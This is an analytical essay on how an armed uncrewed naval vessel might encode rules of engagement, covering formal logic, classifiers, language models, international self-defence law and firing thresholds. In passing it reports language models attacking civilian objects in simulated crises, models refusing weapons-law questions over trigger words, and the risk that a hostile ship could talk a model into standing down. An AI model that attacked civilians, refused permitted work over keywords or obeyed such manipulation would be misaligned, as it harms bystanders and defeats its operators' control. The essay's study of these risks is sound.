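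*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) describes a naval version of the logical approach. The missile maker Raytheon funded the project at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Planners write a mission as a set of goals, constraints and end conditions in a format that both people and machines can read. Standard software then checks for contradictions and missing steps, and planners can run queries to check whether the mission meets the rules of engagement. Finally, they simulate the mission.

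In one of their scenarios, an adversary uses deception to make a hospital ship appear to emit a warship's signals. A simple version of the uncrewed system detects the signals, launches its weapons and commits a war crime. A second version first tries to identify the ship and needs a human's authorisation for lethal force. It holds fire, reports the threat and searches for the real source. The researchers wrote the scenario to illustrate this difference, so it does not show how often either version would fail at sea. The second version's safety also depends largely on human authorisation. Its design allows supervisors to give that authorisation in advance, in which case the commander would not be checking the hospital ship at the time of the encounter.

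### Learned classifiers and fixed rules

No fixed list of sensor readings defines an attack, so a designer may train a classifier to recognise attacks and apply fixed rules to its output. The classifier takes in the radar track, the pictures and the radio log, and estimates the probability that a ship is attacking, such as 0.93. The software converts this number to a yes or no using a threshold, then applies the fixed rules as if the answer were certain.

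A threshold turns an uncertain score into a yes-or-no decision, which hides much of the uncertainty. If the rule requires 0.95, the vessel holds fire at 0.94 and may fire at 0.96, although a burst of sea spray could account for the difference. Designers can reduce the effect of such brief changes by requiring the score to stay high for, say, 30 seconds. But with so few real attacks to compare with the scores, they cannot easily check whether 0.95 corresponds to a 95% chance of an attack.

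Another safeguard is to let the learned part of the system restrict force but never authorise it. Musandu would allow a weapon to use unsupervised learning, in which software finds patterns without labelled examples, to constrain or inspect a proposed attack but not to start one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a similar restriction for AI agents in general. In its design, a learned component can block an action or require further approval, but it can never turn a refusal into permission.

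This works well for a rule that allows return fire, because fixed criteria could detect incoming shots and a classifier could then only add reasons to wait. It offers much less protection under a rule about hostile intent, where the fixed rule can't be applied until the classifier flags that intent. The classifier's output then meets the condition for using force, even if the classifier has no formal authority to permit it.

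### Language models that read the order

With a language model, the order would not have to be translated into numbers. Software would give the model a written description of the encounter and the text of the order, and the model would output whether the order allows force and, if so, what kind. A second program would turn that output into a command. The model could take account of facts the drafters had not listed, such as a towline on the cutter's deck, and could apply words like "reasonable" without a numerical definition.

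*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on the rules with 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. It covered 21 models, most of them small or older than today's best. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 tied for the highest average, 95.4%, and the lowest was 81.1%. Guessing would score about 33%, since most of the sample questions offer three answers.

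A high score on this test is weak evidence that a model could command a vessel. In one question, a unit has already identified hostile intent, and the model must say how much force the rules allow. The correct answer restates the American limit on a response in self-defence. A model can choose that answer even if it cannot recognise hostile intent or work out how many shots are required.

In the study, Claude 3.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3 8B also refused to answer some questions on weapons control, apparently because words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" triggered their safety training. Refusals were rare, and on an armed vessel a refusal would probably mean not firing. But a commander would find it hard to plan around a vessel that stopped responding because of a word in its orders.

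Models may also break rules they have learned. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) ran GPT-4o and two other models through 90 simulated crises, and all three attacked civilian objects. An uncrewed vessel's model would also have to read the other ship's transmissions, so a hostile captain could try to talk it into standing down, or a third party could imitate the cutter and send it threats.

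### Rules of engagement as legal instruments

Blycha and colleagues' proposal combines several of these methods. Its main idea is to pair each rule in ordinary language with a precise clause that software can enforce, without requiring the two to mean the same thing. In their example, the duty to act "as a good agent" is paired with a clause that requires a ticket-buying program to ask for instructions five times a day and to buy nothing if nobody answers. The clause controls one piece of conduct and leaves the question of what makes a good agent to a person or a court.

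A separate component checks each proposed action against the clauses. It can allow the action, deny it, escalate it to a named person, or forward it to a central system that holds more information. If the parties choose, a person or a language model can also judge the action against the ordinary-language rule. An action that satisfies the precise clause but seems to break the ordinary-language rule can then go to a person for a decision.

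For a military system, officers would enter the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the mission plan as clauses of this kind. Some clauses would run on dedicated hardware inside the vessel, so they would still apply if the vessel lost its communications link. For chosen types of attack, a commander and a legal officer might both have to approve before the weapon could fire. For each decision, the system would record the clause, its version and the officer responsible.

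The evidence so far comes from language models that give public-sector advice, not from weapons. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kereopa-Yorke and Praino, who put a fixed rule layer around four leading models. Across about 12,600 scored responses, the layer improved every model. In an earlier test of ten models, a thinner layer cut the gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates from 95.9 to 21.9 percentage points. These results suggest that an outer layer can make different models behave more alike, but they provide little evidence about whether it would judge a cutter correctly. The proposal's military example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone, and Blycha and colleagues leave the judgments that make an attack lawful to the commander and the legal officer.

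### Translating one rule for the cutter

A program needs a number or a list for almost every part of the order "proportionate force may be used against a vessel showing hostile intent." A drafter would also have to cover the word *imminent*, which comes from the definition of hostile intent, and whether force is *necessary*. The table shows one possible translation, with invented values.

| Term | Encoded condition or response | When the cutter meets it |
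|---|---|---|
| Hostile intent | Course passes within 0.1 nautical miles, speed is over 20 knots, two hails go unanswered, and the estimated chance of attack is at least 99% | Course, speed and silence: within minutes. The 99%: depends on the classifier |
| Imminent | Arrival in three minutes or less at current speed | After 12 minutes, at 1.2 nautical miles |
| Necessary | Radio, lights and warning shots have all failed, and 60 seconds have passed since the last warning shot | After 12 minutes, if the last warning shot comes after 11 |
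| Proportionate | One burst of 20 rounds at the stern, then reassess. Stop if the cutter turns away or slows below 20 knots | Limits the response |

The 99% threshold implies a judgment about how bad firing on a harmless ship is compared with losing the vessel. Let *p* be the chance that the cutter is attacking, *C* the harm of firing on a harmless ship and *V* the harm of losing the vessel. Firing does less expected harm than waiting only if *pV* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, so *p* must exceed *C* / (*C* + *V*). The threshold is 99% if a government considers firing on a harmless ship 99 times as bad as losing the vessel, and 90% if it considers it nine times as bad.

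Whether the cutter reaches 99% then depends on assumptions someone made ashore. With the invented rates from the crisis example, two independent alarms would put the chance of attack at about 99%. If harmless ships also behave aggressively and set off false alarms 20% of the time, the same two alarms put it at 54%. The program would permit force under the first assumption but not the second, even though the cutter's behavior is the same.

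In software, "imminent" becomes a time to arrival, and three minutes is a poor choice. Suppose the cutter is coming to offer a tow and can stop within half a nautical mile. Its captain can hold 24 knots until nearly 14 minutes into the approach. The rule would allow disabling fire at 12 minutes, when a cutter coming to help would still have the same speed and course as one coming to ram.

A drafter could shorten the time limit to one minute. If the rescuer brakes evenly over the last half mile, it will be one minute away at 0.32 nautical miles, travelling at 19.2 knots. The rule would spare it, but only because it was 0.8 knots below the rule's speed threshold. If a ship of hundreds of tons really were trying to ram it, the uncrewed vessel would have one minute to stop that ship. Neither time limit covers a cutter that halts 2 miles away and opens fire with a deck gun, because the cutter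 is no longer approaching. The American rules avoid this difficulty because "imminent" in them does not have to mean immediate, but a fixed time limit removes that flexibility.

In software, firing counts as "necessary" once the vessel has tried a list of warnings. A captain would ask more broadly whether there is any way to avoid firing. The vessel might start its engines and leave, or let the cutter's crew board while its government protests. The drafter could add these options, but the program would still check only the alternatives on its list. It would also count a hail as failed if the cutter's radio was broken.

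In software, "proportionate" becomes a cap on ammunition, such as 20 rounds. A cap is easy to enforce and would prevent some of the worst outcomes. But 20 rounds may be too many against a cutter whose crew only wants a closer look, and too few against one about to ram a crewed ship nearby. Setting the cap also means deciding in advance that protecting a machine can justify shooting at a ship with 60 people aboard. A captain who could see those people might refuse to fire.

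### When rules conflict

Even a short set of orders can contradict itself. One rule may require a radio warning before any shot, while another forbids radio transmissions to keep the vessel hidden. Software needs a preset way to resolve such conflicts, and several exist. The ethical governor checks prohibitions first, so a ban always overrides a duty to fire. Some commercial systems for controlling access to data likewise let a denial override a permission. In Musandu's design, if two rules give different answers for the same target, the weapon cancels every pending action and waits for new data.

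Letting the ban take precedence is cautious, but it reverses the priority in the US standing rules, under which limits on the mission never reduce the obligation of unit self-defence. A program that obeyed every prohibition could therefore leave a vessel passive when those rules would oblige a crewed ship to respond. If the program instead cancelled both actions, an opponent who learned which behaviour triggered the conflict could repeat it to keep the vessel from firing.

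Exceptions cause similar trouble. A general rule might forbid firing within 12 nautical miles of a coast, an exception might allow it in self-defence, and a further exception might forbid even that near a harbour. Programmers have been able to code layered exceptions since at least 1986, when Sergot and Kowalski published a version of the British Nationality Act as a logic program. But they need to know which rule takes priority, and written rules of engagement may leave that to the commander.

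### Testing and legal review

Rules written in formal logic have an advantage in testing, because engineers can prove things about them. In model checking, engineers describe every state the program can be in, and software searches all of them for a violation. They could check, for example, whether the vessel can ever fire at a ship less than 60 seconds after its last warning shot. The search either shows that this cannot happen in the model or produces a sequence of events in which it does. According to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), researchers have used model checking to give guarantees about an autonomous aircraft whose plans involved ethical decisions. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) recommends that the law require producers of autonomous robots to supply a specification, the software and a proof that a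 computer can check.

Such a proof covers what the program does with its inputs, not whether the inputs are true. It could show that the vessel always waits 60 seconds after a warning shot, but not that the cutter is a threat. Testers have to try classifiers and language models on many cases, especially to rule out rare errors. If *n* independent, realistic trials produce no wrongful shot, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show with the same confidence that the vessel would fire wrongly in fewer than one in 10,000 harmless encounters, they would need about 30,000 trials without an error.

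No navy can stage that many encounters at sea, so most would have to be simulated, with captains who behave as the designers expect. The Pentagon's directive requires more than simulation. As Scharre quotes it, autonomous systems must go through "rigorous hardware and software verification and validation" as well as realistic developmental and operational testing.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires its parties to review new weapons for legality. Blycha and colleagues point out that retraining or updating a model can change a weapon's behaviour after its review, so the system in use is no longer the one reviewed. They propose registering the exact version that lawyers examined, and withdrawing or narrowing the weapon's authority if a later check finds an unauthorised change.

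Rules of engagement make this harder, because commanders change them often. Lowering the threshold in the cutter example from 99% to 90% takes a few keystrokes, but it could change whom the vessel fires on as much as a new model would. Reviewers could approve a range of settings instead of a single one and bar commanders from going outside it. They would also need to test combinations of settings, since a low threshold may be safe with a five-minute warning period but dangerous with a one-minute one.

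### Software that permits force and software that only forbids it

*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* distinguishes rules, which typically specify what a system can do in a given context, from constraints, which specify what must not happen. The difference matters most in cases nobody foresaw. If no rule or constraint covers a case, a vessel that may fire only when a rule allows it will hold fire, while one that may fire unless a constraint stops it can shoot.

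A system that only forbids force is therefore safe only if whatever proposes the shot is reliable. If a remote operator proposes it, the software acts as a second check and could refuse to fire because the operator had skipped a warning or the cutter had turned away. But the vessel can still attack without any person deciding to if another program proposes the shot. The ethical governor checks shots proposed by another program, although it also requires a rule that calls for force, which blocks some shots that its prohibitions miss.

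Musandu objects that a governor with a limited set of constraints could become a "functionality choke" that blocks legitimate attacks and makes the weapon useless. This objection is serious for a weapon facing missiles, where a few seconds' delay can sink a ship. It is weaker for an uncrewed vessel facing a cutter in a crisis, because wrongly blocking a shot may lead only to the loss of the vessel. The Phalanx arrangement suggests that the weapon could reasonably fire automatically at missiles, while a human decides whether to fire at ships with people aboard and software can veto that decision. If the link fails, the software can still veto a shot, but no human can propose one, so the vessel needs separate instructions for losing contact.

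### Consistency and judgment

The main argument for encoding rules is that software will follow them every time, giving the same answer to the same input even after a night under attack. Investigators can also run the recorded data through the software again to see exactly why the vessel fired. Work cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and people made most of those errors.

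Precise rules may also hold up better under pressure than vague ones. Bell (2025), a US Army colonel, draws this lesson from submarine warfare in *Navigating the Minefield*. Treaties between the world wars tried to restore the old rule that a warship must see to the safety of a merchant crew before sinking their ship, but governments on both sides abandoned it in the Second World War. Bell concludes that abstract principles are not enough and recommends adapting rules of engagement to autonomous weapons. But his example also shows the limits of precision, since the rule about merchant crews was fairly specific and governments still dropped it when it put them at a disadvantage, and they could change a rule in software with less public notice.

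Consistency is also a drawback when a rule is wrong, because every vessel that carries it makes the same mistake. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that poorly drafted clauses can do more harm than they prevent, and that clauses don't limit anything they leave out.

The opposing claim is that nobody can specify judgment in advance. Cole and colleagues' warning that no checklist can settle hostile intent supports this claim, as does the translation above, in which every number failed in some plausible case. Blycha and colleagues answer that drafters can regulate conduct instead and leave the judgment to a person. That works well for a limit such as "fire no more than 20 rounds", but it does not help a vessel that must decide alone whether the cutter is hostile, because the decision to fire then depends on that judgment.

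Language models weaken the claim, since they can apply a standard that nobody has reduced to numbers. If a camera showed sailors on the cutter's foredeck with a towline, a fixed rule would not cover this unless a drafter had thought of towlines, while a language model might recognise an offer of help. But the navy would lose much of the appeal of encoded rules, because its lawyers could no longer read the rule and know in advance what the vessel would do, and a small change in how the software described the scene could change the model's answer.

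## May an uncrewed vessel use force to defend itself?

International law does not forbid an uncrewed vessel from firing in self-defence, but its owner must meet the same conditions as for any other use of force before a war. These conditions are hard to meet when an attack endangers only a machine. Governments also disagree about the legal status of uncrewed vessels. In the cutter example, one government might see its coast guard enforcing the law, while the other might see an attack on a warship.

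### The UN Charter and the Caroline test

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans states from threatening or using force against one another, with two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Five powers can each veto a Council decision, so in a crisis involving one of them, self-defence is usually the only legal ground for using force.

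Read literally, Article 51 allows a state to defend itself only once an attack has begun. Many governments and lawyers also accept anticipatory self-defence, which is force against an attack that is about to happen. The usual standard is the Caroline test, which comes from a dispute over an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

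Leys adopts this test in his analysis of autonomous weapons in crises and describes the disagreement over it. The lawyer Yoram Dinstein holds that Article 51 rules out preventive force, though a state may intercept an attack to which the enemy seems irrevocably committed. Another lawyer, Thomas Franck, thought it absurd to make a state wait for a first strike that might be decisive. For a ship or aircraft under threat, the two views can lead to the same answer. Dinstein would let a pilot fire first once an enemy missile system had locked on, because he would consider the attack already in progress. Governments seem wary of relying on anticipation alone. Israel, for example, at first described its 1967 strike on Egyptian forces as a response to an attack that had already begun.

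For most of the cutter's 15-minute approach, firing on it would fail the Caroline test. The uncrewed vessel's commander, who is still connected by the link, has time to deliberate and a choice of means, since the vessel could start its engines and leave. The case for firing is stronger when the cutter is 1 nautical mile away and the link has failed. Software that applied the looser American definition of "imminent" could fire earlier, while the Caroline test still forbade it.

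Webster's wording also assumes that a person makes the decision. Two and a half minutes is plenty of time for a computer to process the situation, but it gives an officer who has just learned of the problem very little time to deliberate. If the officer's time is what counts, a state could create its own emergency by sending a vessel where its link to the officer is unreliable, and a court might hold that against the state.

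### National and unit self-defence

National self-defence is a state's right under Article 51 of the UN Charter, and governments decide when to invoke it. Lawyers disagree about whether a commander acting in unit self-defence exercises that right on a small scale or has a separate right under customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding.

The disagreement matters because not every use of force is an armed attack. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held that only the "most grave" uses of force are armed attacks. Lesser force is still illegal, but under this view it gives the victim state no right to respond with force under Article 51. A ship that came under brief machine-gun fire might then be unable to rely on its state's right of self-defence, although few people would expect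 its crew to hold fire. A separate right of unit self-defence would cover that case.

The United States rejects the ICJ's threshold and treats any unlawful use of force as an armed attack. The American military takes this position in its handbook on naval law, according to the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander’s Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022). Valencia objects in *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules* (2022) that such a low threshold makes it easier to claim self-defence and that Washington should have negotiated it with other maritime powers.

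Even under the ICJ's view, some coast guard tactics could qualify as armed attacks. Raul Pedrozo of the US Naval War College said in an interview with SPIL Mumbai that high-pressure water cannon can severely injure or kill people, and that ramming has been a method of war for thousands of years. But a water cannon used against an uncrewed vessel can only damage property, so the same act may be less grave.

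The Lowy Institute's *South China Sea's next legal frontier* asks whether an uncrewed warship can claim self-defence at all. No international court appears to have decided this. If the vessel counts as a unit with a remote commander, the commander could defend it like any other ship. If it is only the controlling ship's equipment, the unit is the crewed ship itself, which is 100 nautical miles away and in no danger. The American rules seem to support protecting the vessel, since they treat force that directly hinders a mission as a hostile act. The problem largely disappears when the vessel is guarding a crewed ship, because unit self-defence extends to friendly forces nearby.

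### Proving that the attack was real

Iran sued the United States for destroying Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988. In its *Oil Platforms* judgment (2003), the ICJ held that a state claiming self-defence must prove the facts of the attack against it. Leys expects good sensor recordings to make this easier, except for weapons like the Harpy, which destroys its data when it hits its target. An uncrewed vessel's data could also be lost if return fire destroys the vessel. Leys proposes that autonomous weapons transmit their data before they fire.

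Recordings would prove only part of the case, because they could not show what the cutter's captain intended. The cutter's government would also have to trust files that a rival navy had made and stored.

The ICJ called the test of necessity "strict and objective, leaving no room for any 'measure of discretion'". A court applying a purely objective standard asks only whether an attack was really happening. Under a subjective standard, it asks whether the state believed so, and under a mixed one, whether that belief was reasonable. Leys notes that some scholars still see room for subjectivity, but he expects autonomous weapons to push the law further towards the objective standard. Investigators can interview a soldier who fired, but they can't reliably find out why a complex AI system fired.

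This argument is stronger for learned classifiers than for fixed rules, which investigators can replay, or remote operators, whom they can question. Leys accepts that when people and software decide together, a court may examine the people's reasons.

An objective standard would also conflict with rules of engagement that ask only for a reasonable belief, because a commander could follow those rules and still put the state in breach of the law. Admiral Crowe judged it reasonable for the Vincennes to fire, but the airliner it shot down was not attacking anyone. Leys argues that a reasonable mistake is no defence, because *Nicaragua* requires force to be necessary in response to an armed attack. He relies on the legal scholar David Linnan, who found little support in precedent or scholarship for a right of mistaken self-defence.

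Software that fires on a probability is then almost certain to fire some unlawful shots over time. If a vessel fires whenever it correctly estimates a 99% chance of attack, about one shot in 100 will hit a ship that was not attacking. The owner would be responsible for that shot even though nobody made an error.

### Roff on killing to protect a machine

Roff (2015), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Jus ad Bellum Proportionality*, argues that a state cannot justly fight even a clearly defensive war with autonomous weapons. *Jus ad bellum* principles govern when a state may go to war. One of them, proportionality, requires the war's relevant benefits to at least equal its harms. Her argument is mainly moral rather than legal, and she considers a state that responds to an unjust threat with machines alone.

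Self-defence usually justifies killing because an attacker endangers people. A machine cannot die, so an attack on it threatens only property directly, and American law generally bars people from using lethal force to protect property. A government could reply that the machines are defending the state itself. Roff answers that it must then consider what happens if the machines fail and people have to fight in a second round. She adds up the benefits *b* and harms *h* of every round:

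*P* = Σ (*bᵢ* − *hᵢ*)

The response is proportionate only if *P* is at least zero. Suppose firing on the cutter brings 5 units of benefit and 3 of harm, and the retaliation adds 1 of benefit and 8 of harm. Firing looks worthwhile on its own, at +2, but the retaliation brings the total to −5.

Roff cites evidence that American drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia bred resentment and helped terrorist groups recruit. She argues that fighting with machines would make a peace settlement harder to reach and start an arms race. Given these long-term effects, she concludes that a state may have to put some of its own people at risk for its response to be proportionate.

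Her evidence for the later harms is limited. She calls her arguments conjectural, and much of the research she cites on how hatred prolongs wars concerns civil wars. She notes in a footnote that 67 of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended in a negotiated settlement. A single armed vessel on patrol is also very different from a war that one side fights entirely with machines.

Leys replies that the legal test is much narrower than Roff's. It compares the force used in the attack and in the response, along with the casualties and damage, and does not require a government to count every later consequence. He adds that domestic rules on defending property do not govern wars between states. This is a good answer on the law, but Leys leaves open whether Roff is right morally.

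He also accepts part of her point about property. He thinks proportionality may require an autonomous weapon to hold its fire if an attack endangers only the weapon and returning fire would endanger people. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide by legal experts to the law on cyber operations, gives some support to the other side, since it assumes that an attack on property can be an armed attack. But even if the cutter's attack gave the vessel's owner a right of self-defence, the response would have to be proportionate.

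Whether firing on the cutter would be proportionate depends on how proportionality is defined. If it means weighing the harm on each side, killing some of the 60 people aboard the cutter to save a $40 million uncrewed vessel is very hard to defend. If it means using only the force needed to stop the attack, which is roughly the American rule, disabling fire could be proportionate even though only a machine is at risk. The vessel's owner would still have to show that firing was necessary, since it might have let the cutter take the vessel and then demanded its return.

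### Can an unordered shot be an "armed attack"?

Leys argues that if the uncrewed vessel wrongly fires first and no commander ordered the shot, the cutter's government might have no right to respond with force. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ held that sending armed bands into another state can be an armed attack, but that supplying them with weapons is not. Leys reads this as a distinction between sending people and sending weapons. He finds support in *Oil Platforms* and *Corfu Channel* (1949), in which he thinks the ICJ suggested that naval mines do not amount to an armed attack.

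This reading stretches all three judgments. *Nicaragua* concerned weapons given to rebels, who decided how to use them, whereas a navy that deploys its own armed vessel has not handed it to anyone. A missile strike can clearly be an armed attack, even though a cruise missile has no soldiers aboard. In *Oil Platforms*, the ICJ did not rule out that mining a single warship could amount to an armed attack. It held that the United States had not shown that its strikes were a justified response to an Iranian attack. In *Corfu Channel*, the court rejected Britain's claim that clearing mines from Albanian waters was lawful self-protection, which is a separate question from whether laying them was an attack.

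Leys concedes that readers may be sceptical and that a shot ordered by a soldier would plainly count as an armed attack. His more plausible argument draws on a 2005 finding by the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission that local border clashes between small infantry units were not armed attacks, even when people died. If courts treated a machine's unordered shot the same way, its owner would owe reparation, but the victim could not lawfully retaliate with force.

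Such a rule could slow escalation, though the international lawyer Christine Gray criticised the commission's decision. It would also fit badly with American policy. If every unlawful use of force is an armed attack, then when an American vessel wrongly fires on the cutter, the cutter's government gains a right of self-defence against the United States.

### Ship, warship or weapon?

Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, bears its markings, is under the command of a commissioned officer, and is "manned by a crew" under military discipline. Read plainly, this excludes a vessel with nobody on board. *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems* (Nasu and Letts, 2020) traces the definition to a 1907 treaty on converting merchant ships into warships. It finds no evidence that the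 definition's drafters meant to exclude uncrewed craft, which were not an issue at the time.

The table shows the main consequences of each classification.

| Legal class | Right to pass through another state's territorial sea | Right to attack enemy ships in a war | Protection from seizure in peacetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warship | Yes, if the passage is "innocent", though some states demand notice or permission | Yes | Yes |
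| Other government ship | Yes, on similar terms | Not independently | Yes, in non-commercial service |
| Weapon, such as a torpedo or mine | No | Only as a weapon that lawful combatants use | Disputed, but government ownership may be enough |

None of these classes determines whether the vessel may defend itself. Nasu and Letts note that a vessel without warship status could still use force in self-defence. In a crisis, a vessel's status mainly affects where it may go and whether another state may interfere with it.

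The United States holds that an uncrewed vessel can be a warship if a commissioned officer commands it and a crew under military discipline operates it, even remotely. According to the Lieber Institute, the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's most senior officer, decides which craft receive that status. A vessel without warship status may still take part in hostilities as an extension of the warship that launched it. The United States has not joined UNCLOS but accepts most of the treaty as customary law.

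American allies tend to take the same view. Marine Technology News reports that the UK Ministry of Defence told the House of Lords in 2021 that the treaty could be read in light of newer technology. Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues (2025), in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, found that the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand all treat uncrewed craft as ships or vessels in at least some cases. The UK registered 23 of them as vessels in 2021 alone. But Fletcher and colleagues conclude that states do not yet agree enough to establish a customary rule. The Newport Manual, a guide to the law of naval warfare, also supports the view that a warship can be uncrewed, according to some of its contributors, writing in Defense One (2023).

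Valencia, who works with China's National Institute for South China Sea Studies, disagrees. He argues that a vessel has to be a means of transport, and that most American naval drones do not transport anything. His essay appeared on a Chinese think tank's website and is not an official Chinese position. His argument is weaker for the newer medium-sized craft, which can carry containers. Nasu and Letts cite reports that China has deployed its own autonomous submarines, so it may not want to deny uncrewed craft legal protection.

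The American view also has practical problems. Baird Maritime's *Unmanned vessels* warns that if officers can command from afar, a state could turn a merchant ship into a warship by connecting it to a naval officer, then disconnect it when civilian status was more convenient. Opponents would find it harder to know which ships they could lawfully attack. Nasu and Letts add that coastal states might react by restricting the passage of all warships, including crewed ones.

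### If another state seizes the vessel

Sovereign immunity protects a vessel from other states' enforcement powers, so a foreign coast guard may not board, search or seize it in peacetime. In 2016 the Chinese navy took an American underwater glider in the South China Sea. Nasu and Letts conclude that China had no right to do so, because the glider was US government property, whatever its legal classification. Valencia points out, however, that the relevant article of UNCLOS refers only to warships and other government ships, so a drone that is neither may have no immunity under it.

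Ownership can matter as much as design. TWZ's *Chinese Destroyer’s Encounter With U.S. Drone Boat Highlights Future Rules Of Engagement* (2026) describes a meeting near the Philippines between a Chinese warship and a small drone boat owned by a Californian company. Such a boat would probably not have immunity unless it was working for a government.

Nasu and Letts also describe how a coastal state might justify seizing an uncrewed vessel. It could deny that the craft was a ship with a right of passage and call the seizure a countermeasure, meaning an otherwise unlawful act in response to another state's breach. It could argue that a machine able to start a lethal attack by itself threatens the state's security simply by entering the territorial sea. It might even destroy the craft and claim self-defence. In the disputed waters of the cutter example, both governments could sincerely believe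 they were enforcing their own rights.

An illegal seizure does not automatically justify shooting. If the cutter's crew towed the vessel away without firing, the United States could treat that use of force as a hostile act. A government that followed the ICJ would more likely see a lesser violation, for which the owner could protest and demand compensation and the vessel's return. If the vessel fired to prevent the tow, that government might see the shot as the first armed attack.

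### Who answers for a wrongful shot?

The state that deployed the vessel is the most likely to be responsible. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. Leys warns that a government might try to avoid responsibility by arguing that a malfunctioning or hacked weapon was not acting for the state. The argument is weak for a malfunction, because the state chose to arm the vessel, write its instructions and send it to sea. It is stronger if hackers took control, though the owner might still be at fault for poor security.

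Individual responsibility is harder to establish. US policy, as the Lieber Institute summarises it, requires people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. A commander who sent a vessel into a busy strait after learning that its classifier was faulty could plausibly be to blame. But a wrongful shot might result from several reasonable decisions: a contractor's choice of training data, a threshold that officers set ashore and a commander's choice of patrol area. War crimes generally require intent or recklessness, which a machine cannot have, so if no person had either, there may be nobody to prosecute. Some writers would hold manufacturers liable, although Leys cites critics of the idea.

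The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed filling this gap with "war torts", under which a state would owe compensation for serious harm by an autonomous weapon without having to accept moral blame. Leys thinks this could also help governments step back from a crisis, because a leader can more easily accept payment for an accident than ignore an attack. Both parts of this idea have precedents. The United States paid compensation to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655 without admitting liability. When Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, President Trump suggested that a "loose and stupid" officer had done it by mistake.

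An offer of compensation would work only if the cutter's government believed the shot was a mistake. The owner could support that claim by releasing the vessel's instructions and sensor data, but this would also reveal when its other vessels would fire.

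## What should it do when it is unsure or cut off from command?

An uncrewed vessel that cannot tell whether a ship is attacking should normally hold fire, because firing on a harmless crew would do far more damage than losing the vessel. The case for firing is stronger if people nearby are in danger. If the vessel has also lost contact with its commander, its orders may be out of date, because the two governments may have made peace or gone to war since then.

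### How sure must the vessel be?

The 99% threshold in the software example came from weighing the harm of firing on a harmless ship against the harm of losing the vessel. The same formula applies more widely if *F* is the cost of firing on a harmless ship and *M* is the full cost of holding fire during a real attack, including any harm to people nearby. Assume for now that a correct decision costs nothing. Firing then has the lower expected cost only if *p*, the probability that the ship is attacking, meets this condition:

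*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

In the cutter example, suppose firing on a harmless crew does 50 units of harm and losing the uncrewed vessel does 1. The threshold is then 50/51, or 98%. If the cutter were approaching a crewed warship whose loss would also do 50 units of harm, the threshold would be 50%. These values are invented, but the threshold for the uncrewed vessel stays high across a wide range of them. It is 95% if firing wrongly does 20 units of harm, and 99% if it does 100.

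The table compares these thresholds with the chances, calculated earlier, that a single alarm means an attack.

| What the attack would destroy or capture | Cost of wrongly holding fire | Threshold | Ordinary times (9%) | Crisis (71%) | Crisis in which harmless ships also act aggressively (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed vessel | 1 | 98% | Hold fire | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| Uncrewed vessel with secret equipment | 10 | 83% | Hold fire | Hold fire | Hold fire |
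| Crewed warship | 50 | 50% | Hold fire | Fire | Hold fire |

In a crisis, the same alarm can justify firing to save a warship but not to save an uncrewed vessel. An uncrewed vessel that followed a warship's rules would therefore be far too quick to shoot. It could still meet the 98% threshold for firing, since two independent alarms in the simpler crisis case gave a probability of about 99%. But the same two alarms gave only 54% when harmless ships were also behaving aggressively, and the vessel may not be able to tell which situation it is in.

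The threshold should also account for the harm done by a correct shot. Even if the cutter really is attacking, firing may kill sailors and provoke retaliation. If this harm is *E*, the threshold rises to *F* / (*F* + *M* − *E*), provided that *E* is smaller than *M*. With *E* at 0.5, the uncrewed vessel's threshold is 99%. If *E* is as large as *M*, no probability is high enough, and the vessel should hold fire even when the cutter is certainly attacking.

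That could easily happen in the cutter example. If the cost of 50 reflected only the lives of the 60 people aboard, each death would count as about 0.8, so a shot that killed two attackers would do more harm than losing the vessel. A government may reasonably give attackers' lives less weight than those of a harmless crew, but it would still have to count any retaliation against its own people.

### What could make holding fire more costly?

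The capture of a vessel may do more harm than its price suggests, because the other side could study its sensors, software and encryption keys. But for the 71% alarm to justify a shot, the harm from losing the vessel would have to be 20, instead of 1 as in the basic example. Very few secrets on a vessel that patrols alone should be worth that much. If any are, the navy would do better to keep them off the vessel than to shoot at coast guards to protect them.

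Nearby crews change the result much more. If the uncrewed vessel is escorting a tanker, holding fire could cost lives, and the threshold may fall to around 50%. But *p* must then be the probability that the cutter is attacking the *tanker*, and a captain who plans to seize a drone may not want to harm anyone on another ship. An escort is also likely to have people close by who can watch the cutter, so the navy has less reason to leave the decision to software.

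The best argument for a lower threshold is that a vessel that never fires may invite harassment. If other crews learn that they can safely tow such vessels away, the owner may lose many of them. The formula can account for this by adding future losses to *M*. If each further loss also counts as 1, holding fire would have to lead to 19 more losses before the 71% alarm justified a shot. Protests, escorts and demands for the vessel's return can also discourage seizures, without killing anyone.

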